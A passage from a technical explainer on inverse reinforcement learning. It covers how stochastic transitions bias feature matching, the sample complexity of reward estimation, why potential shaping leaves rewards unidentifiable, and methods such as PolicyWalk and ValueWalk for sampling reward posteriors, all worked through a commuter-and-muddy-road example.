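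Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact account of the discrepancy. They study a standard form of feature matching, which they call min-max inverse reinforcement learning. It chooses the weights under which the recorded trips fall least short of the best attainable value, counting the entropy bonus as part of that value. With their temperature written as $1/\beta$, every trajectory satisfies

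$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_t \ln \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t) \;=\; \Big[J^*(w) - \sum_t w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big] \;+\; \sum_t \delta_t,$$

$$\delta_t = V_w(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V_w(s') \mid s_t, a_t\right].$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the soft policy for weights $w$, $V_w$ its soft value and $J^*(w)$ that value averaged over starting states. The left side measures how improbable the choices were, and a maximum likelihood method minimises it. The bracket is the shortfall, which the min-max method minimises. Each $\delta_t$ is luck, the value of the state that the demonstrator reached minus the value to expect after that action. (The sum also includes the luck of the starting state.)

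The luck on a clean trip along the short road is $0.3m$, because the traveller expected to lose that much and lost nothing. With $\beta = 1$, the terms are as follows.

| Cost of mud, $m$ | Shortfall | Luck | Sum, $-\ln P(\text{short} \mid m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −1.03 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | −1.98 | 6 | 4.02 |

Minimising the shortfall selects $m = 20$ and minimising the sum selects $m = 0$. On a muddy trip the luck is $-0.7m$. Clean trips are just common enough to offset this, so luck averages zero over many trips, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with unlimited data the two methods minimise the same function, up to a constant factor. If the transitions are deterministic, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the two methods do this with any amount of data.

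Bayesian methods that use only the likelihood avoid the problem, but approximations can reintroduce it. To convert Q-values into rewards, Bajgar and colleagues need the average value of the possible next states. In continuous environments, they estimate this average by default from a single next state, which may come from a recorded demonstration. The inferred reward for that step is then off by the discounted difference between that state's value and the true average. This error doesn't affect their likelihood, which uses only Q-values, but it does affect the prior, which is applied to the inferred rewards.

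### How much data luck costs

In a small sample luck can reverse the conclusion. In a large one it makes the estimate less precise, and standard statistical theory says by how much. Let $n$ be the number of trajectories and $\hat w$ the min-max estimate. If the weights are identifiable and $n$ is large, the errors in $\hat w$ are approximately normal with covariance

$$\frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1} G\, H^{-1}.$$

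$G$ is the covariance of the feature totals across trajectories. $H$ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how strongly the expected features respond to a change in the weights. When that response is weak, noise in the features produces a large error in the weights, which is why $H^{-1}$ appears on both sides of $G$.

At the fork, only one weight is unknown, so $G$ and $H$ are single numbers. With a true penalty of $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, locals take the short road with probability $q = 0.622$. The number of slips per trip has variance $G = pq(1 - pq) \approx 0.152$, and the curvature is $H = p^2 q(1-q) \approx 0.021$. After 100 trips, the estimate of $m$ has a standard error of about 1.8, compared with about 0.7 for maximum likelihood, which uses the choices and ignores the slips.

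Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarise the loss of precision in a single number, the effective dimension $d_\star = \operatorname{tr}(G H^{-1})$. The expected squared error, measured in the directions and units that $H$ defines, is approximately $d_\star / n$. To see where luck enters, they split $G$ into the variance from the demonstrator's choices and the variance from the transitions. If the model of the demonstrator is right, the choices contribute exactly $d/\beta$, where $d$ is the number of unknown weights:

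$$d_\star = \frac{d}{\beta} + \operatorname{tr}\left(G_{\text{transitions}}\, H^{-1}\right).$$

With deterministic transitions the second term is zero and the effective dimension is at its minimum, $d/\beta$. With random ones it can be a good deal larger. For the single weight at the fork, the formula works out as

$$\beta d_\star = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p\,(1-q)} \approx 7.2,$$

so feature matching needs about seven times as many trips as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision. With a slip probability of 0.1 the figure is about 50. Rare hazards are bad for the method because the few slips that occur dominate the counts, while a modest change in the penalty barely alters how many the model expects. The same imbalance appears in what the locals earn. At $m = 5$ and $p = 0.3$, luck accounts for 98% of the variance in their returns and their choices for the other 2%.

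The asymptotic formula is standard. The 2026 paper proves that it also holds with high probability for finite samples, once the number of trajectories passes a threshold. The squared error is then at most of order $d_\star/n$, plus a remainder that shrinks as $1/n^2$. Earlier results bounded the excess loss only at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, at which quadrupling the data halves the bound. The guarantee also covers demonstrators who do not fit the model, in which case the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights instead of the true ones. For deterministic transitions and a correct model, a matching lower bound shows that no method can do better than order $d/(\beta n)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper contains no experiments.

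*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to demonstrations from several environments with the same reward. It defines the effective dimension slightly differently, as the number of identifiable weight directions multiplied by the largest ratio of feature variance to curvature in any direction of any environment. The effective dimension is again at least the number of directions divided by the rationality coefficient, with equality when the transitions are deterministic. Because the definition uses the largest ratio, adding demonstrations from a fork with a slip probability of 0.1 to those from the original fork would raise the effective dimension from 7 to 50. That loosens the guarantee, although the extra demonstrations can only help a learner that uses them well.

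### Why not always use the likelihood?

At the fork, the learner can easily correct for luck because it knows the slip probability. It counts the expected 0.3 slips for every short trip instead of the number that occurred. Matching these corrected counts gives the same answer as maximum likelihood.

The correction is harder in longer tasks. Replacing what happened after an action with what was likely to happen requires predicting what the demonstrator would have done in states that could have followed but didn't. Those predictions depend on the weights the learner is trying to find. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) mention this difficulty in a footnote. They suggest fitting the model to the raw counts, running the resulting policy in the environment to get better counts, and repeating. They also warn that the likelihood behind this procedure is not convex.

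Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex loss is a global minimum, so gradient descent can reach the best weights. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the negative log-likelihood need not be, using an example with two states, $x$ and $y$, in which the demonstrator makes two choices. The demonstrator starts in $x$ and chooses between an action that always leads to $y$ and one that leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. At the second step, the demonstrator can either collect the current state's reward, $\theta_x$ or $\theta_y$, or receive zero. The data are a single trajectory in which the demonstrator chooses the random action, lands in $y$ and collects $\theta_y$.

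| $(\theta_x, \theta_y)$ | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 |
| (−1, 3), halfway between | 1.64 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 |

The function is higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so it is not convex. A program that searches downhill may therefore finish in different places depending on where it starts.

The learner can therefore choose between the min-max method, which is tractable but whose estimate is affected by luck in the transitions, and the likelihood method, which is more precise but may be hard to optimise. If the model is correct, the likelihood method's effective dimension is $d$, compared with $\beta d_\star$ for the min-max method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that the likelihood method could close the gap to the best possible precision under random transitions, but they have not proved it. It is still unknown whether any algorithm is both statistically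 optimal and computationally tractable, even for small problems with finitely many states.

With three candidate values of $m$, a learner can compute all three likelihoods without optimising anything, so feature matching would be a poor choice. The trade-off becomes serious when there are many weights and trajectories are long. Even then, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a learner using feature matching will do roughly as well as the demonstrator, though with few trips luck also affects how accurately the learner estimates the feature expectations it should match.

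### When the slip probability is unknown

So far the learner has been given $p = 0.3$. Without that value, the choices determine only the product $pm$, because $D = 2 - pm$ depends on $p$ and $m$ only through their product. A mud penalty of 6 with a slip probability of 0.1 gives $D = 1.4$, and so does a penalty of 2 with a slip probability of 0.3. Locals with $\beta = 1$ take the short road on 80% of trips in both cases. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates the same ambiguity with a person who would rather have treasure than a carrot but recommends the path to the carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach.

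The learner needs only the product to choose a road at this same fork, but it needs the separate values if something changes. Suppose another short road replaces the first, also 2 steps long and with a known slip probability of 0.5. If $m = 6$, the difference in value is $2 - 3 = -1$ and the long road is better. If $m = 2$, it is $2 - 1 = 1$ and the short road is better.

Outcomes are now informative, because the transition probabilities differ between the learner's hypotheses and no longer cancel. Five clean trips on the original short road have probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ if $p = 0.1$ and 0.17 if $p = 0.3$. If the learner initially gave the two explanations equal probability, the clean trips favour the first by about 3.5 to 1. They also raise its estimate of how bad mud is, and this time the inference is sound, because if some locals still go the long way round when slips are rare,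 slipping must be unpleasant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) addresses this kind of problem by estimating the reward and the transitions jointly.

A learner that first estimates $p$ and then treats the estimate as exact will be overconfident about $m$. Suppose it has established that $pm = 1.5$ and estimates $p$ from 20 trips on the short road. If the true value is 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 gives $m = 7.5$ and an estimate of 0.4 gives $m = 3.75$, although the locals' choices are the same. Locals who fear the mud also seldom take the short road, so the record contains few trips for estimating the hazard that matters most. A learner that can take the road itself can estimate $p$ from its own trips.

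### Two sources of error in the reward

Metelli and colleagues showed in 2021 how to separate the error that comes from estimated transitions from the error that comes from an incompletely known demonstrator. Lindner and colleagues extend the result to tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$. Both papers assume an optimal demonstrator and, instead of selecting one reward, keep the whole feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. At step $h$, each feasible reward has the form

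$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{demonstrator never takes } a\}.$$

$V$ can be any function of the state and the step, and it becomes the value function. $A$ can be any nonnegative function, and it gives the loss from taking an action that the demonstrator avoids.

Now replace the true transition probabilities $P$ and the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ with estimates, $\hat P$ and $\hat\pi^E$, while keeping $V$ and $A$ the same. The result is a reward $\hat r$ in the *estimated* feasible set, and its distance from $r$ satisfies

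$$|r_h - \hat r_h| \;\le\; A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a \mid s) - \hat\pi^E_h(a \mid s)\big| \;+\; \sum_{s'} V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

The first term comes from the demonstrator's policy and the second from the transitions. An error in a transition probability does the most harm when the next state has high value, while an error in the estimate of the demonstrator's policy does the most harm when the action greatly reduces reward.

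For example, suppose the true slip probability is 0.1 and the penalty is 6, so the short road is worth $-2.6$. A learner that assumes a slip probability of 0.3 and keeps the penalty at 6 would value the road at $-3.8$. To explain the locals' behaviour equally well, it must reduce the cost of the two steps from 2 to 0.8. This error of 1.2 equals the error in the probability, 0.2, multiplied by the penalty of 6.

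The theorem guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward close to each true possibility. A learner could meet this condition by keeping a uselessly large set, so Lindner and colleagues also require every reward in the estimated set to be close to some true possibility. They measure closeness by how well the resulting policies perform, because an error in a hard-to-reach state has little effect on performance.

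Standard concentration inequalities then give the number of samples the learner needs. If it can sample a next state and a demonstrator's action for any state it likes, then apart from logarithmic factors a sufficient number is of order

$$\frac{H^5 R_{\max}^2\, S A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. One factor of $H$ disappears if the reward is the same at every step, and the bound then agrees with the one from 2021. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner which has to explore the environment by acting in it needs no more than this in the worst case.

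*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) proves that a set of rewards learned in one environment remains accurate in another if a coverage condition holds. Roughly, the states and actions that matter in the new environment must not be much rarer in the original data. If every local in the record took the long road, the condition fails for any new environment where travellers use the short one.

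Bajgar and colleagues observed in 2025 that all the earlier work on sample complexity, including a 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues, assumes a perfectly rational demonstrator. Observing such a demonstrator once in each state is enough to learn an optimal policy, and the remaining samples are used to estimate the transitions. When the demonstrator makes mistakes, the policy term also shrinks slowly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do allow for a noisy demonstrator, but they take the transition probabilities as given, so their guarantee does not cover a learner that has to estimate both the policy and the transitions.

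## Reward differences that demonstrations cannot reveal

More data would reduce most of the uncertainty described so far. With enough trips, a learner can estimate the locals' choice probabilities and the chance of slipping to any desired precision. Some uncertainty about the reward would still remain, because different rewards can produce exactly the same choice probabilities.

### Muddy boots or an ugly road

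Suppose a commuter makes the trip every day and starts each day in boots that are either clean or muddy. The short road takes 2 steps and leaves the boots muddy for the next day with probability 0.3. The long road takes 4 steps and always leaves them clean. Old mud wears off on the way, so tomorrow's boots depend only on today's road. Each step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and $\beta = 1$. The learner knows all this and considers two explanations of the commuter's choices:

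- the boots reward, under which each day that starts in muddy boots costs 5;
- the road reward, under which muddy boots cost nothing, but the short road is ugly and each trip along it costs an extra 1.35.

| Boots | Road taken | Boots reward | Its Q-value | Road reward | Its Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Short | −2 | −33.5 | −3.35 | −33.5 |
| Clean | Long | −4 | −34.15 | −4 | −34.15 |
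| Muddy | Short | −7 | −38.5 | −3.35 | −33.5 |
| Muddy | Long | −9 | −39.15 | −4 | −34.15 |

Under both rewards and in both kinds of boots, the short road's Q-value is 0.65 higher, so the commuter takes it on 66% of days. The learner's estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 0.21 after 100 days and about 0.02 after 10,000 days. But the odds between the two explanations remain the same as in the prior.

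While the roads stay as they are, the two rewards also agree on how much better one policy is than another, so the ambiguity does no harm. Suppose the short road gets worse, raising the chance of muddy boots to 0.5. The gap under the boots reward becomes $2 - 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 5 = -0.25$, so the long road is better. The gap under the road reward is still 0.65.

### Potential shaping

The road reward is the boots reward with a particular kind of change. Choose any function $c(s)$ of the state and set

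$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s,a].$$

The demonstrator receives an extra reward $c(s)$ for being in state $s$, but the reward one step earlier is reduced by the discounted expected value of $c(s)$. For the commuter, $c$ is 5 in muddy boots and 0 in clean ones. The extra 5 cancels the penalty for a muddy morning, and the reward for taking the short road the day before falls by $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 5 = 1.35$.

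To see why behaviour stays the same, put $Q^*(s,a) + c(s)$ into the Bellman equation for the new reward:

$$R'(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') + c(s')\big)\right]$$
$$= R(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$$
$$= Q^*(s,a) + c(s).$$

The term $c(s')$ comes out of the maximum because it is the same for every action. The two expectations of $c(s')$ then cancel, however random the transitions are. The Bellman equation has only one solution when $\gamma < 1$, so the shifted Q-value is the new Q-value. Every Q-value in a state shifts by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change, because they depend only on differences within a state. The same argument works for soft Q-values, since adding a constant to every term inside a log-sum-exp adds that constant to the result.

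This kind of change is called potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it preserves optimal policies.

### How much ambiguity remains

For a soft-optimal demonstrator who visits every state, shaping is the whole ambiguity once $\beta$ has fixed the scale of the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability. For each function $v(s)$, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal with $v$ as its value:

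$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a].$$

Unlimited demonstrations determine the logarithm but do not restrict $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state. The commuter's reward has four entries, and the policy provides two independent constraints on them. Of the two remaining degrees of freedom, one adds a constant to every reward, and the other trades a dislike of muddy boots against a dislike of the short road.

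Setting $v$ to zero gives an odd but valid explanation, in which the reward is $\ln \pi$ divided by $\beta$. The commuter would get −0.42 for the short road and −1.07 for the long one, and nothing after today would affect the choice. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove the corresponding result for Boltzmann demonstrators who use ordinary Q-values. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds a second kind of ambiguity, because only the average over next states affects behaviour. At the original fork with $m = 5$, the short road's average reward is −3.5. This could come from −2 for a clean trip and −7 for a muddy one or, if the traveller likes mud, from −5 and 0.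 If the slip probability rose to 0.5, the averages would be −4.5 and −2.5. The long road's reward is −4, so the first traveller would then favour the long road and the second the short one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old behaviour can have any expected value.

A perfectly optimal demonstrator's choices constrain the reward much less than an erring demonstrator's do. If $m$ is the penalty for a day in muddy boots and $u$ is the extra penalty for a trip on the short road, the gap between the roads is $2 - 0.27m - u$. The erring commuter's 66% share shows that $0.27m + u = 1.35$. An optimal commuter would take the short road every day, which shows only that $0.27m + u$ is less than 2. In general, the rewards consistent with an optimal demonstrator form the feasible set that Lindner and colleagues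 estimate, which contains every combination of a shaping term and a penalty for the actions the demonstrator avoids.

### States that nobody visits

These results concern policies, but a learner sees only trajectories. If a bridge stays closed throughout the recordings, the reward on the far side could be anything. A demonstrator that sometimes errs will eventually visit every reachable state, so with unlimited data only unreachable states cause this problem. An optimal demonstrator also avoids reachable states that are not worth visiting. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but Skalse and colleagues point out that they cannot be high enough to make a detour better than the path the demonstrator took.

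With limited data, rarely visited states are hardly better than unreachable ones, since the record may contain nothing about them.

### Invisible directions in weight space

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features rules out many shaping terms, because most functions $c(s)$ produce a change that no such sum can match. Changing the weights by a vector $\xi$ changes the reward by $\xi \cdot \phi$. This change is undetectable from demonstrations if and only if $\xi \cdot \phi$ is a shaping term everywhere the demonstrator can go, whatever its values elsewhere.

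Suppose the commuter's features include muddy boots and trips on the short road. Lowering $m$ by 1 and raising $u$ by 0.27 adds 1 to the reward on muddy mornings and subtracts 0.27 for each short trip. This is the shaping term with $c = 1$ in muddy boots and 0 in clean ones, so demonstrations cannot reveal this change. Removing either feature makes this change impossible. The data then give $m = 5$ if the short-road feature is removed, or $u = 1.35$ if the muddy-boots feature is removed. Both models fit perfectly, so the fit does not indicate which feature to leave out.

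Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express the condition through the curvature matrix $H$ of the min-max loss, also known as its Hessian. For tasks with a fixed number of steps,

$$\xi^\top H\, \xi = \beta \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[A_\xi(s_t,a_t)^2\right].$$

$A_\xi(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ when $\xi \cdot \phi$ is used as the reward. It is the amount by which the action's Q-value under the demonstrator's policy exceeds the average for that state. The invisible directions make this sum zero and form the kernel of $H$, the set of vectors that $H$ maps to zero. In the commuter's invisible direction, taking the short road lowers the reward by 0.27 today and raises the expected reward by 0.27 tomorrow, so neither road has an advantage.

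The kernel is the same at every weight vector, and moving the weights in any direction in the kernel leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along the whole line in that direction, not just near its peak. If any such direction remains, the $H^{-1}$ in the earlier formula for the estimate's error does not exist.

The layout of the environment also affects which reward differences demonstrations can reveal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small gridworlds with the same two features. It shows that unlimited feedback in the first leaves a strictly larger set of possible weights than in the second, and some of those weights fail in the second. Feedback in the second yields a reward that works in both.

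### Why a narrow posterior can mislead

Because the likelihood is constant along an invisible direction, the relative probabilities there are exactly those of the prior, after any amount of data.

Suppose two learning programs, Anna's and Ben's, observe the commuter for long enough to determine that $0.27m + u = 1.35$ exactly. Both started with independent Gaussian priors on $m$ and $u$ centred on zero. Anna set her program's priors expecting the roads to differ little in appeal, while Ben set his expecting muddy boots to matter little.

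| Learner | Prior standard deviation of $m$ | Prior standard deviation of $u$ | Posterior for $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 10 | 0.1 | 4.99 ± 0.37 |
| Ben's | 0.5 | 10 | 0.00 ± 0.50 |

The two programs predict the commuter's choices equally well. But if the chance of muddy boots rises to 0.5, Anna's program recommends the long road and Ben's recommends the short one, both with high confidence.

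The posterior in Anna's program is especially easy to misread. Its standard deviation for $m$ fell from 10 to 0.37, and only part of that precision came from the demonstrations. They determined only the combination $0.27m + u$, and the prior on $u$ supplied the rest. Comparing each weight's posterior width with its prior width would not reveal this. It is safer to calculate the invisible directions and compare the prior and posterior along them, or to repeat the inference with a quite different prior.

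### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one reference action in every state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, calls this the anchor-action assumption and traces it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). It works because any remaining shaping term would have to be zero for the reference action $a_0$:

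$$c(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[c(s') \mid s, a_0].$$

The largest absolute value of $c$ would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is possible only if $c$ is zero everywhere. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the assumption to a known average reward in each state under any chosen reference policy. The average might come from other data that includes recorded rewards, or from a convention such as making the rewards in each state sum to zero.

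The resulting reward is unique, but it is correct only if the assumption is. If the learner assumes that the long road is worth −4 whether the boots are clean or muddy, it will infer the road reward, even if the commuter hates muddy boots. The sum-to-zero convention gives 0.325 for the short road and −0.325 for the long one, again with no penalty for muddy boots. An outside option such as buying nothing may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero, but few actions in a driving or walking task have such an obvious reference value.

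### Watching in a second environment

Demonstrations under different conditions can remove the ambiguity without any assumption about an action's reward. If the chance of muddy boots rises to 0.5 and the commuter's reward stays the same, the new choices determine $0.45m + u$. Together with the old value of $0.27m + u$, this determines both weights. The commuter would now take the short road on 44% of days under the boots reward and on 66% under the road reward.

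The method fails when a non-constant shaping term in one environment is also a shaping term in the other, *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Cao and colleagues prove that if this never happens, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. With transition matrices $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ for each action and discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, identification up to a constant is possible if and only if

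$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The matrix has a column for each of the $2n$ unknown values, one per state in each environment. The required rank is $2n - 1$ because the constant cannot be determined. For the commuter's two environments, the matrix is 4 by 4 and has the required rank of 3.

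Even when the condition is met, estimates can be imprecise if the environments are nearly alike. With 10,000 days of data from each environment, the standard error of the estimate of $m$ is about 0.16 when the slip probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, but about 3.3 when they are 0.3 and 0.31, although the rank is 3 in both cases. Rolland and colleagues also warn against checking the rank of estimated transition matrices, because small errors can change it.

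A second discount factor can also distinguish the two rewards in a single environment. A commuter with the boots reward and a discount factor of 0.5 cares less about tomorrow's boots, so the gap between the roads grows from 0.65 to 1.25. Under the road reward it stays at 0.65. But the learner needs the correct discount factor for each commuter. If it wrongly assumes 0.7 for the impatient commuter, it will find a perfect fit at $m = 10$ and $u = -1.35$, which describes a person who strongly dislikes muddy boots and enjoys the short road.

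*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in a toy experiment. With two demonstrators, some reward reproduced both policies for every assumed pair of discount factors, and about 40% of these rewards performed poorly on new tasks. In experiments with its full sets of demonstrators, only the true discount factors fitted.

Demonstrations cannot reveal some rewards, however many environments the learner uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which no action can affect. A reward for sunshine adds the same amount to the Q-value of every action in a given state, so it does not affect which action is chosen. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable when the state contains such a variable. This does little harm as long as the weather remains uncontrollable. They also give conditions under which an unidentified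 reward still produces optimal behaviour in a new environment.

### Restricting the possible rewards

A learner can also rule out most shaping terms by assuming that the reward has a particular form. If the reward depends only on the current state, the actions available there differ only in where they lead, so their probabilities reveal differences in value between the next states. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the next state, some state has two actions that give the function different expected values. The condition fails if, say, every action in an outward state leads to a homeward state and vice versa. Adding 1 to the reward of every outward state and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the reward of every homeward state would not change any choices.

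The commuter's environment meets the condition, but the assumption is false there because the roads differ in length. A learner that makes the assumption anyway concludes that the commuter takes the short road to get muddy boots, and values them 2.41 more per day than clean ones. The fit is again perfect. In larger problems, a false assumption like this often leaves the equations with no solution, so the learner can at least detect the problem.

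Sparsity is a weaker restriction. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity and low rank to select among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Counting nonzero weights would not help in the commuter example, because either $m$ or $u$ alone explains the behaviour. Penalising the total size of the weights would favour $u = 1.35$ over $m = 5$, but only because 1.35 is the smaller number.

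Demonstrations can reveal more about the reward when the task has a known end date. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward that doesn't change over time can be identified up to a constant from a task of fixed length, if the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths and the learner knows what the final state is worth. On the commuter's last day before retirement, the condition of the boots the next day no longer matters, so the commuter takes the short road with probability 0.88 under the boots reward and 0.66 under the road reward. But if the commuter has to return the boots clean to the employer and the learner doesn't know this, the last day is as ambiguous as the others.

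## Computing the posterior and checking its calibration

The learner at the fork could compute the posterior by hand because it had only three candidates. With ten unknown weights and ten possible values for each, it would have ten billion candidates and would have to solve a planning problem for every one.

Planning takes many steps even in the commuter's problem, which has only two kinds of boots and two roads. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with every value at zero and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. For the boots reward, it takes 78 rounds to bring both states' values within 0.01 of the right answer. When the states are images, planning means training a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar point out that this can take hours and that a Bayesian method would have to repeat it thousands of times. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with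 Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) still gives planning for every sample as the reason that inference takes so much computation.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir avoided listing every candidate by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move from candidate to candidate so that, over many steps, the time spent at each is proportional to its posterior probability. Suppose the learner has seen one trip on the long road and is currently at $m = 5$. It picks another candidate at random, say $m = 20$. If the new candidate is more probable, the learner moves there; otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the new candidate's probability divided by the current one's. With equal priors and likelihoods of 0.378 for 5 and 0.982 for 20, it always accepts a move from 5 to 20 but accepts the reverse move only 38% of the time, so it spends about 2.6 times as long at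 20 as at 5. Because the method uses only ratios, the learner never has to add up the probabilities of all the candidates.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, applies this to whole reward vectors:

1. Choose a random reward vector from a grid of possible ones and find its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of the *current* policy under the new reward. For a fixed policy these are a linear function of the rewards, so this step is cheap.
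4. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, improve the policy by a few rounds of planning, starting from the old one.
5. Accept or reject the new reward as above, and return to step 2.

Neighbouring rewards usually have the same or similar optimal policies, so most steps need little planning. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that with a uniform prior over the rewards of $N$ states, the number of steps needed grows only as $N^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem requires the largest reward to shrink as $1/N$. Rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy, which is why they regard this requirement as harmless, but it does change the likelihood unless $\beta$ rises to compensate. If $\beta$ does rise, their bound grows exponentially with $N$. The theorem is therefore reassuring mainly for demonstrators who choose nearly at random.

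Small steps also make successive samples so alike that a long run may contain little independent information, and a run that never leaves one region will make the posterior look too narrow. The usual check is to start several walks in different places and see whether they end up covering the same range.

### ValueWalk

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculation round. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and reads the rewards off the Bellman equation. For the commuter, suppose it proposes −33.5 for the short road in clean boots and −38.5 in muddy ones, with the long road 0.65 lower in each case. Then

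$$R(\text{clean, short}) = -33.5 - 0.9\,(0.7 \times -33.5 + 0.3 \times -38.5) = -2,$$

$$R(\text{clean, long}) = -34.15 - 0.9 \times (-33.5) = -4.$$

One line of arithmetic for each reward replaces the 78 rounds. The proposed Q-values give the likelihood directly, and the rewards give the prior.

The prior needs a correction, because equal volumes of Q-values do not correspond to equal volumes of rewards. If $\bar P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy that the Q-values imply, the density becomes

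$$p_Q(Q) = p_R\big((I - \gamma \bar P)\,Q\big)\,\det(I - \gamma \bar P).$$

The determinant changes only when the optimal policy does. Across the commuter's four possible policies, it ranges from 0.07 to 0.13, about a factor of two. Bajgar and colleagues found that omitting the determinant made no significant difference to their samples.

Without a planner inside the loop, the gradient of the posterior with respect to the Q-values is also easy to compute. ValueWalk uses this gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that proposes distant candidates which are still likely to be accepted. The experiments also include a version of PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler, to separate the effect of the sampler from that of removing the planner. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, which is the equivalent of one independent draw.

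| Grid | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampler | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 6 × 6 | 9.00 | 4.18 | 0.71 |
| 12 × 12 | 246.43 | 18.44 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, a thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk about 13 minutes. The better sampler accounts for a factor of 13 in this speedup, and working with Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. The researchers compared the two methods' samples on the 3 by 3 grid and found no significant difference for any state.

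The samples from that grid also show why the joint distribution matters. The demonstrator always headed for a corner where the task ended. The corner's reward was positive in most samples but mildly negative in some, since a person may also go there to escape somewhere worse. In those samples, the other states' rewards were negative too. A separate interval for each state would not show this connection.

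For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that produces Q-values. It took between 2 and 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as landing a spacecraft, so anyone with a larger problem needs a faster method.

### Rankings instead of planning

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had already escaped the planning problem by using a different kind of evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, takes trajectories that someone has ranked in pairs. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$ is

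$$P(i \prec j \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j)}{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_i) + \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \Phi_j)},$$

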